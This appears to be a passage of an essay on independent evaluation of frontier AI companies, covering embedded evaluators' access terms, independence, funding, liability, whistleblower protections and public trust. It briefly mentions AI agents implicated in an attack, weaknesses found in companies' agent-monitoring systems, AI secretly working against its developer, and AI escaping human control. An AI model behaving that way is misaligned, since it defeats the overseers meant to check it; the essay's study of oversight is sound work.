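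In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

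Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. If an engineer tells them that a manager ignored a warning, the terms Mowshowitz quotes bar Apollo from publishing this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

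Transluce's six-week pilot starts in December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction because a company's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released. However, it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose directors, unlike Transluce, can choose to stop a release.

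A company can also protect itself by limiting what outside investigators may examine. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the summer. METR spent six days at OpenAI under an agreement that excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. METR's new assignment covers a training run, so OpenAI has now allowed scrutiny of a subject it excluded from the earlier investigation.

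### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The field is small enough that such ties are common. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

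METR has protected itself better against financial pressure. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier companies' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026, so METR could survive financially without Anthropic's goodwill, but it would lose access to Anthropic's models that it can't buy elsewhere.

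METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply protect its friends. It corrected the August report, and had earlier found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Its staff have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents. But an evaluator can be honest about errors of detail and still share a company's basic outlook, such as the belief that careful people should keep building AI.

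Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank can't send those supervisors away, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can end the arrangement. Even bank supervisors can get too close to the people they watch. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank. The New York Fed denied it.

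A commercial evaluator's financial interests can make its findings less believable. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it helps clients adopt Claude, so a damning report could hurt its own sales.

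An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays auditors. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

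AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing who inspects them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, has raised the idea that "auditees can pay but not select". Judging whether an AI model is secretly working against its developer is harder than measuring smoke, so random assignment of inspectors would probably help less if only a few organisations had the skill to do it.

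### Liability, whistleblowers and disclosure

Outside rules help because a company can't withdraw them. In Anthropic's survey, legal liability was the top choice at 47%, well ahead of independent watchdogs with real power at 29%. Liability works even if nobody knows a leader's motives, because a company that must pay for harm has a selfish reason to prevent it.

Liability deters the worst disasters less well because a company can't pay more than it has. Once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, roughly ten times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. Victims would also have to prove that a model caused their losses, often using records the company holds.

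Employees may know about a danger years before it reaches a court. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed says the company objected to how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. Embedded evaluation depends on staff feeling safe to talk to evaluators. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list.

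Mandatory disclosure can give outsiders something to check. From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Companies can't cancel the audits if they dislike the results, though a summary may leave out as much as METR's redacted report did.

In 2026, AVERI tested a Google model inside a sealed computing environment where Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. The test weakens the claim, often made by companies, that they can't let outsiders test their models without exposing trade secrets. But it still relied on Google's own services to verify that the environment was secure, and nobody published the model's score.

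### Would any of this raise public trust?

There is little evidence that demonstrating safeguards would make a company's stated motives more believable. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* concludes that people will be more likely to trust companies that demonstrate their safeguards. Just Capital asked 2,012 adults to rank their priorities for AI, and they put preventing harm, keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data highest. The survey didn't test whether learning about a company's safeguards made anyone trust it more.

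The present arrangements probably have little effect on public trust, because few people know about them. Most Americans had no opinion even of Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and presumably very few had heard of METR. Good oversight could even lower trust at first. A person who learns from METR that Anthropic understated its acceleration may reasonably trust Anthropic's next report less, even though she is now better informed.

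The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people need ways to tell who deserves trust. She thought more trust was the wrong goal, since trusting an untrustworthy person is a mistake. Others would rely on trust as little as possible. David Hume wrote in 1741 that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave. Under American deposit insurance, for example, a customer with $10,000 in an insured bank doesn't have to wonder whether its chief executive is greedy, because the government will repay her if the bank fails.

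No insurer could repay the victims of an AI that escaped human control, so rules for AI have to prevent harm, and people have to enforce them with incomplete information. The economist Bruno Frey has argued that rules that assume people will behave badly can drive out the goodwill of those who would have behaved well anyway. An evaluator may learn most when an engineer mentions a worry that nobody asked about. The law can protect an engineer who speaks up, but it can't make her do so, and she may be less willing if her company and its overseers treat her as a suspect.
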